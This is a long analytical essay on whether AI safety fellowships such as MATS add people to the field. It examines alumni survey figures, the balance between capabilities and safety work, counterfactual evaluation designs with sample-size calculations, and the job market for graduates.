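This can't be right if the words have their usual meaning. The column includes 13 of the 15 respondents from cohort 8.0, who were fellows in summer 2025 and so were still in the programme, or had just left it, when they answered. It also includes all 18 respondents from the extension that followed and all four from the spring 2024 extension, where MATS had earlier found one person at a lab. In most cohorts, nearly everyone is also marked as working at an AI safety organisation.

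"Frontier lab" may have included any organisation that works with advanced models, or responses may have been miscoded. The survey's bias towards successful alumni could explain only part of such a high figure. Without a definition, the figure isn't a reliable estimate of the share of MATS alumni at frontier labs.

### Alumni in capabilities jobs

Some critics think that programmes like MATS do harm by training people who then make AI more powerful. In the 2024 survey, only one of 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on capabilities, which seems to count against this criticism. MATS had first reported 7%, but that figure included two people who hadn't completed the programme in the period the survey covered and two who answered in September 2024, after MATS had closed the data. Counting the two late respondents would make the share 3 of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers that misleading because it also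 left out other alumni who answered late.

MATS's objection is reasonable and the numbers are tiny, but the three jobs themselves are more informative. According to MATS, two were at Anthropic and involved pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), and the third was at a start-up incubator. So someone who moves from MATS to Anthropic has not necessarily gone into safety, despite the company's reputation.

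According to a later forum comment, apparently by Kidd, MATS's longer-term career data show eight alumni working in safety for every one working on capabilities. If 80% of alumni work in safety, about 10% work on capabilities. That is several times the share in the survey, probably because people in capabilities jobs were less likely to answer it and some alumni changed jobs later.

Ten per cent is also more than twice Clay's 4.5%, but the two figures can be reconciled, because many companies besides the frontier labs do capabilities work and fellows in governance or journalism seldom have the skills for it. If all of the roughly 30 people Clay found working outside safety teams at labs had come from MATS, they would make up 14% of the MATS profiles in his dataset.

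### Does a safety researcher make up for a capabilities researcher?

Whether one alumnus in ten is too many depends on how much harm that person does compared with the good done by the other eight. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, estimated that one additional safety researcher offsets five to ten additional capabilities researchers, reasoning that safety is the much smaller field, so one more person there makes a bigger difference.

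A forum commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people into each field. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the participants went into capabilities research.

The programme has sped up capabilities research too, so it isn't obvious why the ratio should matter. One way to justify it is to estimate how much safety research will be finished before dangerous systems arrive. If capabilities research moves in proportion to the number of people doing it, 5% more people shorten the time available to about 95% of what it was. With 50% more safety researchers, multiplying researchers by time gives 1.5 × 0.95 ≈ 1.43, so the programme has increased the amount of safety research done in time by about 43%.

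On these assumptions, one safety researcher adds 0.1% to safety research and one capabilities researcher adds 0.01% to capabilities research. One safety researcher therefore offsets ten capabilities researchers, which is the top of Kidd's range. A programme with MATS's 8 to 1 ratio does very well by this standard. For every 90 alumni in the two fields, 80 would add 8% to safety and 10 would add 0.1% to capabilities.

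According to the later comment, the break-even point is probably closer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. The relative size of the two fields would justify that ratio on its own only if capabilities researchers outnumbered safety researchers by 100 to 1. Otherwise, the estimate needs a further reason, such as capabilities progress depending more on computing power than on additional staff.

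### Safety work that speeds capabilities

The calculation so far assumes that safety researchers do nothing for capabilities, which Kidd himself rejects. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", and discussed the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want, but it also turned models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. This made them far more useful and helped start the boom that followed ChatGPT.

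This objection is more serious than the one about alumni who take capabilities jobs, because it applies to the eight who work on safety as well as the one who works on capabilities. Suppose the average safety researcher offsets *k* capabilities researchers but also speeds up capabilities as much as *s* of them would. Eight safety researchers and one capabilities researcher then speed up capabilities as much as 8*s* + 1 capabilities researchers, and the eight offset 8*k*. The programme breaks even when 8*s* + 1 = 8*k*, or *s* = *k* − 1/8. If alumni split evenly between the two fields, it would break even at *s* = *k* − 1.

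| One safety researcher offsets (*k*) | Break-even *s*, alumni split 8 to 1 | Break-even *s*, alumni split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 capabilities researcher | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 capabilities researchers | 9.9 | 9 |
| 100 capabilities researchers | 99.9 | 99 |

If Kidd's earlier estimate is right and *k* is about ten, the programme does harm only if the average safety researcher advances capabilities as much as about ten full-time capabilities researchers. That is hard to believe of someone who tests models for deception or writes about regulation. The split between safety and capabilities jobs barely matters, since changing it from 8 to 1 to an even split only lowers the threshold from 9.9 capabilities researchers to 9. At *k* = 1, however, a safety researcher who does nearly as much for capabilities as a full-time capabilities researcher cancels out nearly all of her contribution to safety.

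Some critics also regard safety jobs at frontier labs as part of the harm, because they think such jobs lead people to understate the risks. If 20 of the 80 safety alumni work at labs and are counted as part of the harm, the ratio falls to 60 to 30, or 2 to 1, but the result changes little, with the limit at *k* = 10 becoming 9.5.

But an average can hide a rare and very large effect. At *k* = 10, the programme would break even if its 80 safety researchers together did as much for capabilities as 790 capabilities researchers. Even if 79 of them added nothing to capabilities, the eightieth could cancel the programme's gain by inventing a technique that sped up the whole field of 10,000 by 8%. RLHF may have had an effect that large, though nobody has measured it.

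Kidd is 50-50 on RLHF. He thinks someone else would soon have developed it, since the idea was already in circulation, so its inventors brought the AI boom forward by perhaps a year or two. He also believes the boom brought many people into safety and produced models good enough for important experiments, such as those on AI control. A technique that greatly helps capabilities may also greatly help safety, so it would be unfair to count only one of these effects.

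The most important assumption is therefore about what safety research achieves, which employment data can't settle. The value of *k* depends on whether today's work will still help with much more capable systems. One critic on the forum argues that much of it makes present models reliable enough to sell without bringing anyone closer to controlling stronger ones. If that is right, *k* could be close to zero, and the programme would do harm even if every alumnus went into safety. But if today's methods do carry over, the harm from one alumnus in ten working on capabilities is small compared with the good done by the eight in ten working on safety.

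## Would the same people have entered the field anyway?

The comparison of safety with capabilities researchers gave MATS credit for every alumnus who works in safety, which is too generous.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who reviewed 17 training programmes in 2026, proposes a stricter, two-part test. A graduate's job counts as growth of the field only if the graduate would not have got it without the programme, and if it would not otherwise have gone to someone just as good.

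### Counting the people a programme adds

Suppose a hypothetical programme has 100 fellows, 80 of whom later work in safety. Sixty of them would have done so anyway, and half of the other 20 hold posts that an equally good applicant would have filled. The programme can truthfully advertise that 80% of its fellows went on to work in safety, but it has added ten people to the field. If 70 of the 80 would have worked in safety anyway, it would have added only five, and if 40 would have, it would have added 20.

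The calculation assumes that none of the ten applicants who lost out went on to work in AI safety. If some of them found other safety jobs, the programme added more than ten people.

Economists have measured displacement in ordinary labour markets. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied a French scheme that helped educated young people find work. They varied the proportion of job seekers assigned to the scheme across local labour markets, and chose participants at random within each market. After eight months, those assigned to the scheme were more likely to have a stable job, but the gains didn't last and seem to have come partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help. The net benefit was very small. Displacement was worst where participants competed mainly with other educated workers, and where jobs were scarce.

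AI safety fellows compete mainly with other educated people too. But the French scheme only helped people look for work, whereas a fellowship also trains them for the job. If Kidd is right that safety employers leave posts empty because most applicants aren't good enough, a well-trained fellow may fill a post that would have stayed vacant.

Founders differ because the jobs they create would not otherwise have existed. They can still displace someone, since a new nonprofit may win a grant that would have gone to another one.

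Hardly anyone has asked employers about this. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that came close, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where its headhunting led an employer to hire someone the employer had not been considering. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if that person had not applied, which would take each manager a few minutes.

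### An audit of 17 programmes

The 17 programmes included MATS, Astra, SPAR, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows. Thomas-Walters looked at what each had published about its results. She used AI tools for the first search, then checked every figure against the original page. She is new to AI safety and says she has no stake in any of the programmes.

| What she looked for | Programmes that had published it |
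|---|---|
| Any comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside the main figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had only asked its participants what they would have done otherwise. Yet according to Thomas-Walters, all 17 programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each could form a comparison group from the applicants it rejected.

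She also thought that the programmes with the most money shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one that had paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni work in safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts. Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had probably commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had less reason to commission one. That may be true, but it does little to justify the richer programmes sharing less.

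Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has done several detailed investigations of MATS but never published them. The audit can't show how much evaluation happens in private. But private evaluations don't help applicants, smaller donors or rival programmes, and outsiders can't check their assumptions. At least one organisation responded to the audit by publishing more. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses and was not among the 17, released an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application, and said it would try to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

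Thomas-Walters considered MATS one of the most open programmes, and she based her most pointed argument on its data. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of the alumni who responded said they would have taken part without the stipend, which had recently been $4,800 a month. She argued that people keen enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. MATS may therefore be good at choosing people who would have succeeded without it, and be reporting their success as its own effect.

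That is a good reason for suspicion, but the 30% doesn't measure how many would have entered the field anyway. Willingness to work unpaid is a sign of commitment, but a newcomer also needs skills, contacts and money. Someone can be willing to work for nothing and still fail to find a mentor or an employer. Others may have needed the stipend to pay rent but had a job offer elsewhere.

### What participants say

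The best evidence that the programmes have an effect comes from participants. About two-thirds of the 72 respondents to the MATS survey, or roughly 49 people, had published alignment research during or after the programme. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This must mean 78% of those who had published, or about 38 people, because 78% of all respondents would be 56 people, more than had published. Another 10% said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

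These answers are hard to interpret. Someone who saw a one in ten chance that the paper would not have existed otherwise could answer "possibly", and MATS grouped that answer with "probably". The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, which is much easier to produce than a conference paper.

A few respondents saw downsides to doing MATS. One thought they would otherwise have kept improving as a machine-learning engineer in a job with harder technical problems. Another went into technical research because of MATS and was less than 70% sure this was good.

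In 2023, the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS, Constellation and similar organisations surveyed a broader group of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The respondents included employees of AI labs, staff at safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, reports that 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation it was funding.

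Respondents were free to name a partner or a favourite book instead, so this is decent evidence that organised efforts can change what people do with their lives. It is much weaker evidence about research fellowships. A quarter of respondents named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, while only six people, or 2%, named MATS. University groups and careers advice usually reach people before they would think of applying to a fellowship, and many have decided on the field by the time they apply. But MATS was only about two years old, so few respondents can have been through it.

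The survey also covered only people in the field or close to it, so the 329 respondents were unlikely to include anyone who had attended a programme and then gone back to an old career. Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to find out how well its own grants had worked, which gave the respondents it had funded some reason to answer favourably.

Marius Hobbhahn had studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and already had a grant for safety research, before he joined MATS in early 2023. By the two-part test, MATS gets no credit for his career, because he was already in the field. But he then founded Apollo Research, which he says would not exist without MATS. A study that only counted people in safety jobs would miss this effect.

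### Why their answers are weak evidence

A former fellow can only say what a programme did for her by imagining what she would have done without it. People are bad at this, even when they have no reason to flatter anyone.

*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2020) used data from a randomised experiment to estimate how much an American job-training scheme had helped different participants. It compared those estimates with participants' own opinions of how much the training had helped, and found no relationship. The opinions did correlate with how well participants were doing afterwards and how far they had come since they started. Participants seem to have credited the scheme with their progress, though some of it would have happened anyway.

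*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2018) studied a competition whose winners received an average of $50,000 for their businesses. McKenzie asked the winners how they would have done without the money and compared their answers with the control group's outcomes. The winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Their answers were also a poor guide to which kinds of participant had benefited most.

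MATS alumni may be better than most people at judging what they would have done without the programme, since they are researchers and know about counterfactuals. But they are young and were improving quickly before they arrived. A fellow who publishes her first paper at MATS can't easily tell whether she would have published one six months later at a university. Fellows' answers may still be useful for other purposes. For example, if many fellows say their mentor had no time for them, the programme should probably believe them.

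### Comparing near-miss applicants

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing fellows with near-miss applicants, using a method called regression discontinuity. It would work like this:

1. The researchers decide what counts as success before they see any results. She suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
2. They take the scores that the programme gave its applicants and find the score that separated those it admitted from those it rejected.
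3. They look up where people on both sides now work. Public profiles and conference proceedings supply most of this, so the study doesn't depend on rejected applicants answering a questionnaire.
4. They plot the share of people in safety against the application score, and fit one line to the rejected applicants and another to those admitted.
5. They measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff, which is the estimated effect of admission.

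Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of a programme's fellows later work in safety, compared with 45% of the applicants it rejected. The fellows were stronger applicants to begin with, so admission may not explain the whole 35-point difference. Among rejected applicants, the share who later work in safety rises with their application score and reaches 60% just below the cutoff. Just above the cutoff, it is 70%. In this example, admission raised the chance of a safety career by ten percentage points for applicants near the cutoff, and most of the 35-point difference came from selection.

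The method depends on people just above and just below the line being equally promising, and there is some reason to think they are. In a small set of ratings that Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior safety researchers after getting to know their work. The average rating hardly moved, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. With individual ratings this unstable, a gap of a few tenths of a point is very weak evidence that one applicant is more promising than another. The comparison fails, however, if selectors can see the cutoff and raise a favourite's score to clear it.

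Programmes would also need some kind of permission to use the scores to study careers, because they collected them to choose fellows. Thomas-Walters recommends asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal justification, and adding a checkbox to future application forms.

Even a well-run study could miss the programmes' combined effect. Applicants whom MATS narrowly rejects may go on to Astra or the Anthropic Fellows, so the study would compare MATS with their next-best option rather than with no programme at all. If that option is nearly as good, MATS would seem to have almost no effect, even if the programmes together had a large one.

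The other problem is displacement, which can make a useless programme look excellent. If 50 fellows and 50 applicants who narrowly missed selection were competing for 60 safety jobs, each group might fill 30 without the programme. With it, the fellows might fill 40 and the near-misses 20. Researchers would then find 80% of fellows working in safety, against 40% of near-misses, even though the total number of people in safety had not changed. Only the employers could say how many of those jobs would otherwise have gone to somebody else.

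### How many applicants a study would need

Most cohorts are too small for a reliable answer. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), using a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ work in safety and *p̄* is the average of the two, the number needed in each group is about

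*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 80% of fellows and 60% of near-misses work in safety, *p̄* is 0.7 and the formula gives (1.270 + 0.531)² / 0.04, or about 81 people per group. If the difference is half as large, 80% against 70%, it gives about 293, more than three times as many.

Regression discontinuity needs even more participants than a randomised experiment, because admission and score are so closely related that separating their effects takes a lot of data. In *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, Schochet (2009) concluded that such studies typically need three to four times as many. A World Bank blog post on his work gives a multiplier of 2.75 if scores are normally distributed around the cutoff, and 4 if they are spread evenly.

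| Share in safety, fellows against near-misses | Simple comparison, both groups | Discontinuity, × 2.75 | Discontinuity, × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% against 60% | 162 | About 450 | About 650 |
| 80% against 70% | 586 | About 1,600 | About 2,300 |

The study could need even more applicants in practice. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, a working paper that used data from four earlier studies, puts the multiplier at 9 to 17, mainly because researchers end up relying on people close to the cutoff. Detecting even the 20-point difference would then take at least 1,500 applicants.

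LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so it could never run such a test alone. MATS is better placed because its cohorts are larger. Based on figures in the unsigned selection analysis, directly comparing the roughly 120 people offered places for summer 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about four such cohorts. This comparison would be cruder than a discontinuity design, because the 120 include the strongest applicants as well as the marginal ones, and some people may have moved off the waiting list.

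MATS also has no single score that decides who gets in. A fairly firm cutoff earlier in the process determines which 600 or so applicants may apply to streams. But the streams almost never rank the people who only just pass it, so passing hardly changes their chances of becoming a fellow. A useful study would have to compare the last people each stream chose with the first it turned down.

Thomas-Walters suggests pooling applicants from several programmes. That would solve much of the problem of small numbers, but it would reveal less about any one programme. If the programmes won't cooperate, she would accept a simple comparison of fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection, which is still better than no comparison.

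### Near misses for research grants

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) is a near-miss study of Dutch scientists who applied for a €250,000 early-career grant soon after finishing their doctorates. The funder ranked the applicants and funded those above a cutoff. The study compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked rejected applicants and followed their careers for years afterwards.

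| Later result | Narrowly missed the grant | Narrowly won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the original grant. Yet the researchers found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff.

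Part of the gap arose because some near-misses stopped applying. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, a quarter of near-misses won one, compared with 44% of narrow winners. If near-misses had applied as often as narrow winners and still succeeded a quarter of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant, closing nearly a third of the gap.

Rejection from a safety fellowship can discourage people who would have entered the field if the fellowship had never existed. If rejection persuades a promising physicist that she isn't good enough for AI safety, she will be missing from the field at follow-up, and the programme will get credit for a difference it made partly by discouraging her. A near-miss study could check for this by counting how many rejected applicants tried again elsewhere.

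The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. When other researchers repeated the comparison across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners and 18% of near-misses later won another grant, a difference that could be due to chance. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British medical grants, found that winners later attracted more research income but otherwise did no better overall, although women who won gained more citations than women who didn't.

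In contrast, *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang et al., 2019) found that scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health later outperformed those who narrowly won one. But this may only mean that the stronger losers were the ones who persisted and applied again.

None of these studies closely matches MATS, because the applicants were already scientists and the winners got money without a mentor or a cohort. But these funders kept their scores and let outsiders use them, and the results contradicted what one would probably have guessed.

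### The replies

Some people in the field objected that evaluation would interfere with more urgent work. A commenter with a background in global health suggested randomising one round of MATS admissions among the best applicants. Kidd answered that AI as capable as people may be only a few years away, that slightly worse fellows would waste the best mentors' time, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. MATS also can't force fellows on its mentors.

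This is a fair objection to a full lottery. It is much weaker against a lottery for the last few places, where mentors may be nearly indifferent between applicants. With 20 such places per cohort, though, MATS would need about four cohorts to reach 81 people per group. The objection doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's own proposal, because her study would use decisions that MATS has already made, and no mentor would have to accept anyone or spend any time on it.

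Kidd's main reply was that MATS exists to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not only to bring in those who would otherwise never have come. He added that fellows would presumably take a full-time offer from a good safety organisation if they had one, because it would carry more prestige and MATS doesn't pay that much. So most fellows probably had no such offer when they started, but this doesn't show how soon they would have got one.

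Helping people start sooner could be very valuable, even if they would have entered the field anyway. In the invented programme of 100 fellows, suppose that the 60 who would have entered safety anyway each started six months earlier. That would add 30 years of research, as much as the ten additional people would supply in three years. Bergal quotes a colleague who thought they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but became useful much faster because of a fellowship and a grant. Thomas-Walters accepts that speed matters, and points out that it may be easier to measure than entry. The date of someone's first safety job is usually public, so researchers could compare how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants took to get one.

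Others pointed out that programmes save employers work. A nonprofit with three staff can't interview 500 people, but it can consider those MATS has already picked and trained. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real service, even if every fellow would have found a job anyway, and proposed asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. The argument holds, but it addresses a slightly different question from whether the same people would have entered the field. Cheaper recruitment benefits a frontier lab as much as a nonprofit, and it adds nobody to the field unless the employer uses the savings to hire more people.

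The hardest objection to answer is about exceptional people. Someone who has worked on ML4Good's courses wrote that a course for 15 is really for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The 15th person admitted and the 16th on the list may be interchangeable, but comparing them doesn't show what the top three would have done without the course, because nobody that good was rejected.

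Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have entered AI safety without a programme, so a programme may change their careers least. She conceded that her method measures the effect only near the cutoff. It can help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but it is less suited to deciding whether the programme should exist.

Her reply is plausible, and Hobbhahn partly fits it because he was in the field before MATS. But he also credits MATS with the existence of Apollo, which now employs other researchers. If he is right, that effect could outweigh everything a near-miss study would find among the marginal fellows of his cohort. Nobody can run a statistical test on a single founder, but an evaluator could look for what Hobbhahn was planning before he joined and ask his early colleagues and funders whether they would have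 backed him without MATS.

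## Are there enough posts outside the labs for the people trained?

Hobbhahn created a job for himself, and then for others, by founding Apollo. Most fellows need someone else to hire them, so the number who stay in the independent field depends partly on how many posts it has.

Suppose programmes train 100 people in a year, and organisations outside the labs have openings for 30 of them. The other 70 can join a lab, live on short grants, start their own organisation or leave AI safety, even if all 100 would have preferred a nonprofit. If the programmes double in size and the openings don't, the number without an independent post rises from 70 to 170, whatever the programmes intended. Nonprofits could then choose from a larger group and would probably hire slightly better people.

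The number of openings isn't fixed, because some posts stay empty for lack of good applicants. So it matters which kinds of people are scarce, as well as how many posts there are.

### Graduates and vacancies

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, according to estimates from that spring. The whole field, including the labs' safety teams, had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research and the rest in areas such as policy and advocacy. The fellowships would therefore train about twice as many people in one year as the field employed in 2025.

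The figure of 1,100 is certainly too low. It covers organisations known for safety work, with staff numbers guessed mostly from their websites, and it leaves out many academics. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre, had about 18 technical researchers, but the count included ten.

The number of graduates is also higher than the number of people looking for work, because some are students who return to their degrees and anyone who does two fellowships in a year is counted twice. If the field is really twice as large, at 2,200 people, and grows by 25% a year, it would add 550 posts in a year. If only half of the graduates want a job straight away, 1,000 to 1,250 of them would still be competing for those posts, along with people who never did a fellowship.

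The gap is probably widening. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay apparently by Kidd, reports that applications for MATS fellowships are growing 1.8-fold each year, while the number of researchers in the field is growing 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, there would be almost six times as many applicants but about twice as many researchers.

Job advertisements are another measure of demand. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Żurek (2026) analysed AI safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. Employers asked for research skills in about 1,570 of them, or a little over 500 a year. This count includes all types of employer and all levels of seniority.

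| Employer | Postings in three years | Asking for research skills | Other skills most often wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | 239 | Information security, software engineering |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 205 | Policy, outreach |
| Public bodies | 386 | 186 | Policy, software engineering |
| Universities | 229 | 196 | Policy, information security |

Nonprofits, public bodies and universities together advertised 587 research posts, more than twice as many as the labs. But a lab may hire several people through one advertisement, and many employers fill posts without advertising. More than half of the postings came from organisations that Żurek did not put in any of these groups, many of them small companies.

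Public-sector hiring depends heavily on one employer. The UK AI Security Institute placed 215 of the 386 public-sector advertisements, nearly as many as Anthropic's 253. If the British government cut the institute's budget, a large part of the public-sector job market would disappear.

Few of the advertised posts suit beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations on one day in June. Only 6%, or about four, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. The true share open to beginners may be higher, since about half the vacancies fell into neither group. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* gives a similar account from one applicant, who spent seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships and found entry-level posts practically out of reach for entry-level people. It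 advises those with enough savings to start doing the work without a post.

The labs can't hire everyone who doesn't find a post elsewhere. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. In late August 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 28 open posts in safety, policy and security at OpenAI and 28 at Google DeepMind. The labs are growing fast, but if programmes train well over a thousand job seekers a year, many of them will have to live on grants, take other work in AI or return to their old careers.

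### Who is scarce

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. The main shortage they described was of senior researchers who could supervise others. A nonprofit with enough money for ten junior researchers can't use them well if it has only one person to guide them.

Employers look for people who need little supervision, which rules out many who have just finished a fellowship. They also want to be sure before they hire, and they most trust their own experience of working with the candidate, followed by a strong reference from a researcher they know. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or had only done well under close guidance.

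Because supervisors are scarce, the independent field loses more when labs recruit its senior staff. Suppose a nonprofit has four senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors. If a lab hires one of the four, the nonprofit loses a researcher and the capacity to train two more. A survey of where fellows go after a programme would not show this loss, because the senior researcher may never have been a fellow and the two juniors never got an offer.

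MATS's account is a summary of impressions, and MATS has an interest in the subject because it trains people. But its finding that employers struggle to absorb juniors is more believable because it is awkward for MATS to report.

Experienced people from other industries who might fill the gap can find the field hard to enter. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, operations and technology described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. Employers often want someone who has managed people and also understands AI safety, but few applicants meet both requirements.

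The training also doesn't match many of the posts. Organisers of programmes for non-research staff report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager, for example, may attract hundreds of applications, of which zero to five meet the basic requirements. These organisers have an interest in promoting their programmes, but Żurek's data are consistent with their account. Employers sought management skills for 52% of 349 leadership posts and research skills for under 9%, so a research fellowship is not an obvious preparation for most of them.

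### What labs and nonprofits want

Labs have two kinds of technical safety job, according to the MATS interviews. Researchers test new ideas, much as fellows do. Implementation staff put those ideas into products, and must make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can really learn this second job outside a lab. Labs mostly fill it with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems.

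Former fellows therefore compete mainly for research jobs, which nonprofits also offer. When a lab does hire from outside for its other safety and security work, it often wants people the programmes don't train. Labs asked for information security in nearly half of their advertisements, compared with 37% for research.

Nonprofits have more use for people who can explain things to outsiders. About a fifth of their job advertisements asked for outreach skills, and 30% asked for policy skills. For policy jobs, MATS's interviewees wanted people who had worked in government and knew how officials make decisions. They thought a fellow would learn more from a placement in a congressional office than from writing a policy paper alone. A good technical fellow whom a lab could use at once may therefore need a year or two somewhere else before being useful to a policy group.

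Small organisations presumably also need people who can do several jobs. A three-person nonprofit has no recruiter or finance team, so a researcher there may have to raise money and interview applicants, and a research paper shows little about whether someone can do either.

Labs also pay more. Kidd (2025, *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*) collected the salaries that American safety and effective-altruism nonprofits report in their tax filings, which clustered around $178,000 in 2023. OpenAI's 2026 residents, who are new to AI, earn the equivalent of about $220,000 a year plus equity. The nonprofit figure is three years older, but it mostly covers employees who earn over $100,000, so junior nonprofit staff probably earn much less. For a fellow with both offers, the equity may matter more than the difference in salary.

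### Organisations that alumni founded

Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to join MATS. While there, he decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while hiding other aims. Nobody was building tests for it, he concluded, so he started Apollo. MATS gave him time to look for a gap in the field, which a junior job at an existing organisation might not have.

Apollo had about 19 technical staff in 2025. Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, had about eight, and Decode Research, which makes interpretability tools, had about two. These rough estimates add up to about 29 technical staff.

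MATS claims that about 10% of its alumni co-founded safety start-ups. Kidd put this more loosely in a fundraising appeal, writing that 10% of those who graduated before 2025 had founded "AI safety orgs or teams", which could include teams within existing organisations, perhaps even labs.

MATS had counted 446 fellows by early 2026. At least 98 of them, the summer 2025 fellows, graduated too late to be included in Kidd's figure, so his 10% is at most 35 people. Founders often work in pairs or threes, so these people may have started only 12 to 20 organisations and teams.

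How much this helps other fellows depends on how large the organisations become. Suppose ten fellows in a cohort of 100 start five organisations. If each grows to ten people, including the founders, they will have created 50 posts, enough for half the cohort. If each stays at three people, they will have created 15. The number also falls if the new organisations displace others or close after a year.

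Other programmes seem to produce fewer founders. Pivotal, a research fellowship in London, has 129 alumni and says "a handful" founded organisations. If that means five, the share is about 4%. One of these organisations, Catalyze Impact, helps other people start safety organisations, so counting only its own staff may understate its importance.

*AI safety undervalues founders* gives several reasons why so few people start organisations. Research brings more status, often better pay and easier access to senior people. Those who worry most about catastrophe also tend to be cautious, which doesn't suit founding a company, and some funders have deliberately kept new organisations small. Its author calls the arguments "hot takes" and says he has a conflict of interest as a founder.

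He also credits an earlier programme, a workshop he attended in Berkeley in the winter of 2021–22. Without it, he thinks he would have found it hard to make the contacts that helped MATS grow. Programmes can fairly cheaply provide both the contacts he needed and the time Hobbhahn needed to find a problem, without teaching anyone how to run an organisation.

Founding an organisation still takes the founder out of another job. If Hobbhahn had joined an existing nonprofit, he might have supervised two or three juniors. Founding was clearly better in his case, but a new organisation that never grows beyond its two founders may occupy scarce senior people without training anyone.

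### Training founders and managers

In autumn 2026, MATS opened a track for founders and managers. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, it did so because too few people can take charge of promising ideas, while funding is growing faster than organisations can use it. The first cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December, and fellows can apply for the usual extension.

Mentors include founders and investors. In one stream, fellows spend the first week or two choosing a project and the rest carrying it out. Another stream aims to build companies that supply technology for checking AI systems. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, wants help with events and operations.

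Some of these projects won't create posts for safety researchers. Halcyon, an investor and grantmaker, wants fellows to go through thousands of people in its database and match them with the companies it backs. This could help a graduate find an existing job, but it wouldn't found a new organisation. The stream that asks for experience such as five years at a leading consultancy may do more to ease the shortage of managers, because it could bring in someone who already knows how to run a team.

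The Generator Residency has a similar purpose. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs the SPAR fellowship, organises it with Constellation. The residency planned to take 15 to 30 people for its first run, from June to August 2026, and pay them $6,000 a month plus housing. Residents would propose and carry out a project, such as a conference or a recruitment service for small nonprofits, and some could stay for another three months. Kairos and Constellation hope to find jobs within 12 months of the end for most of the residents who want one, so nobody can judge the result until late summer 2027.

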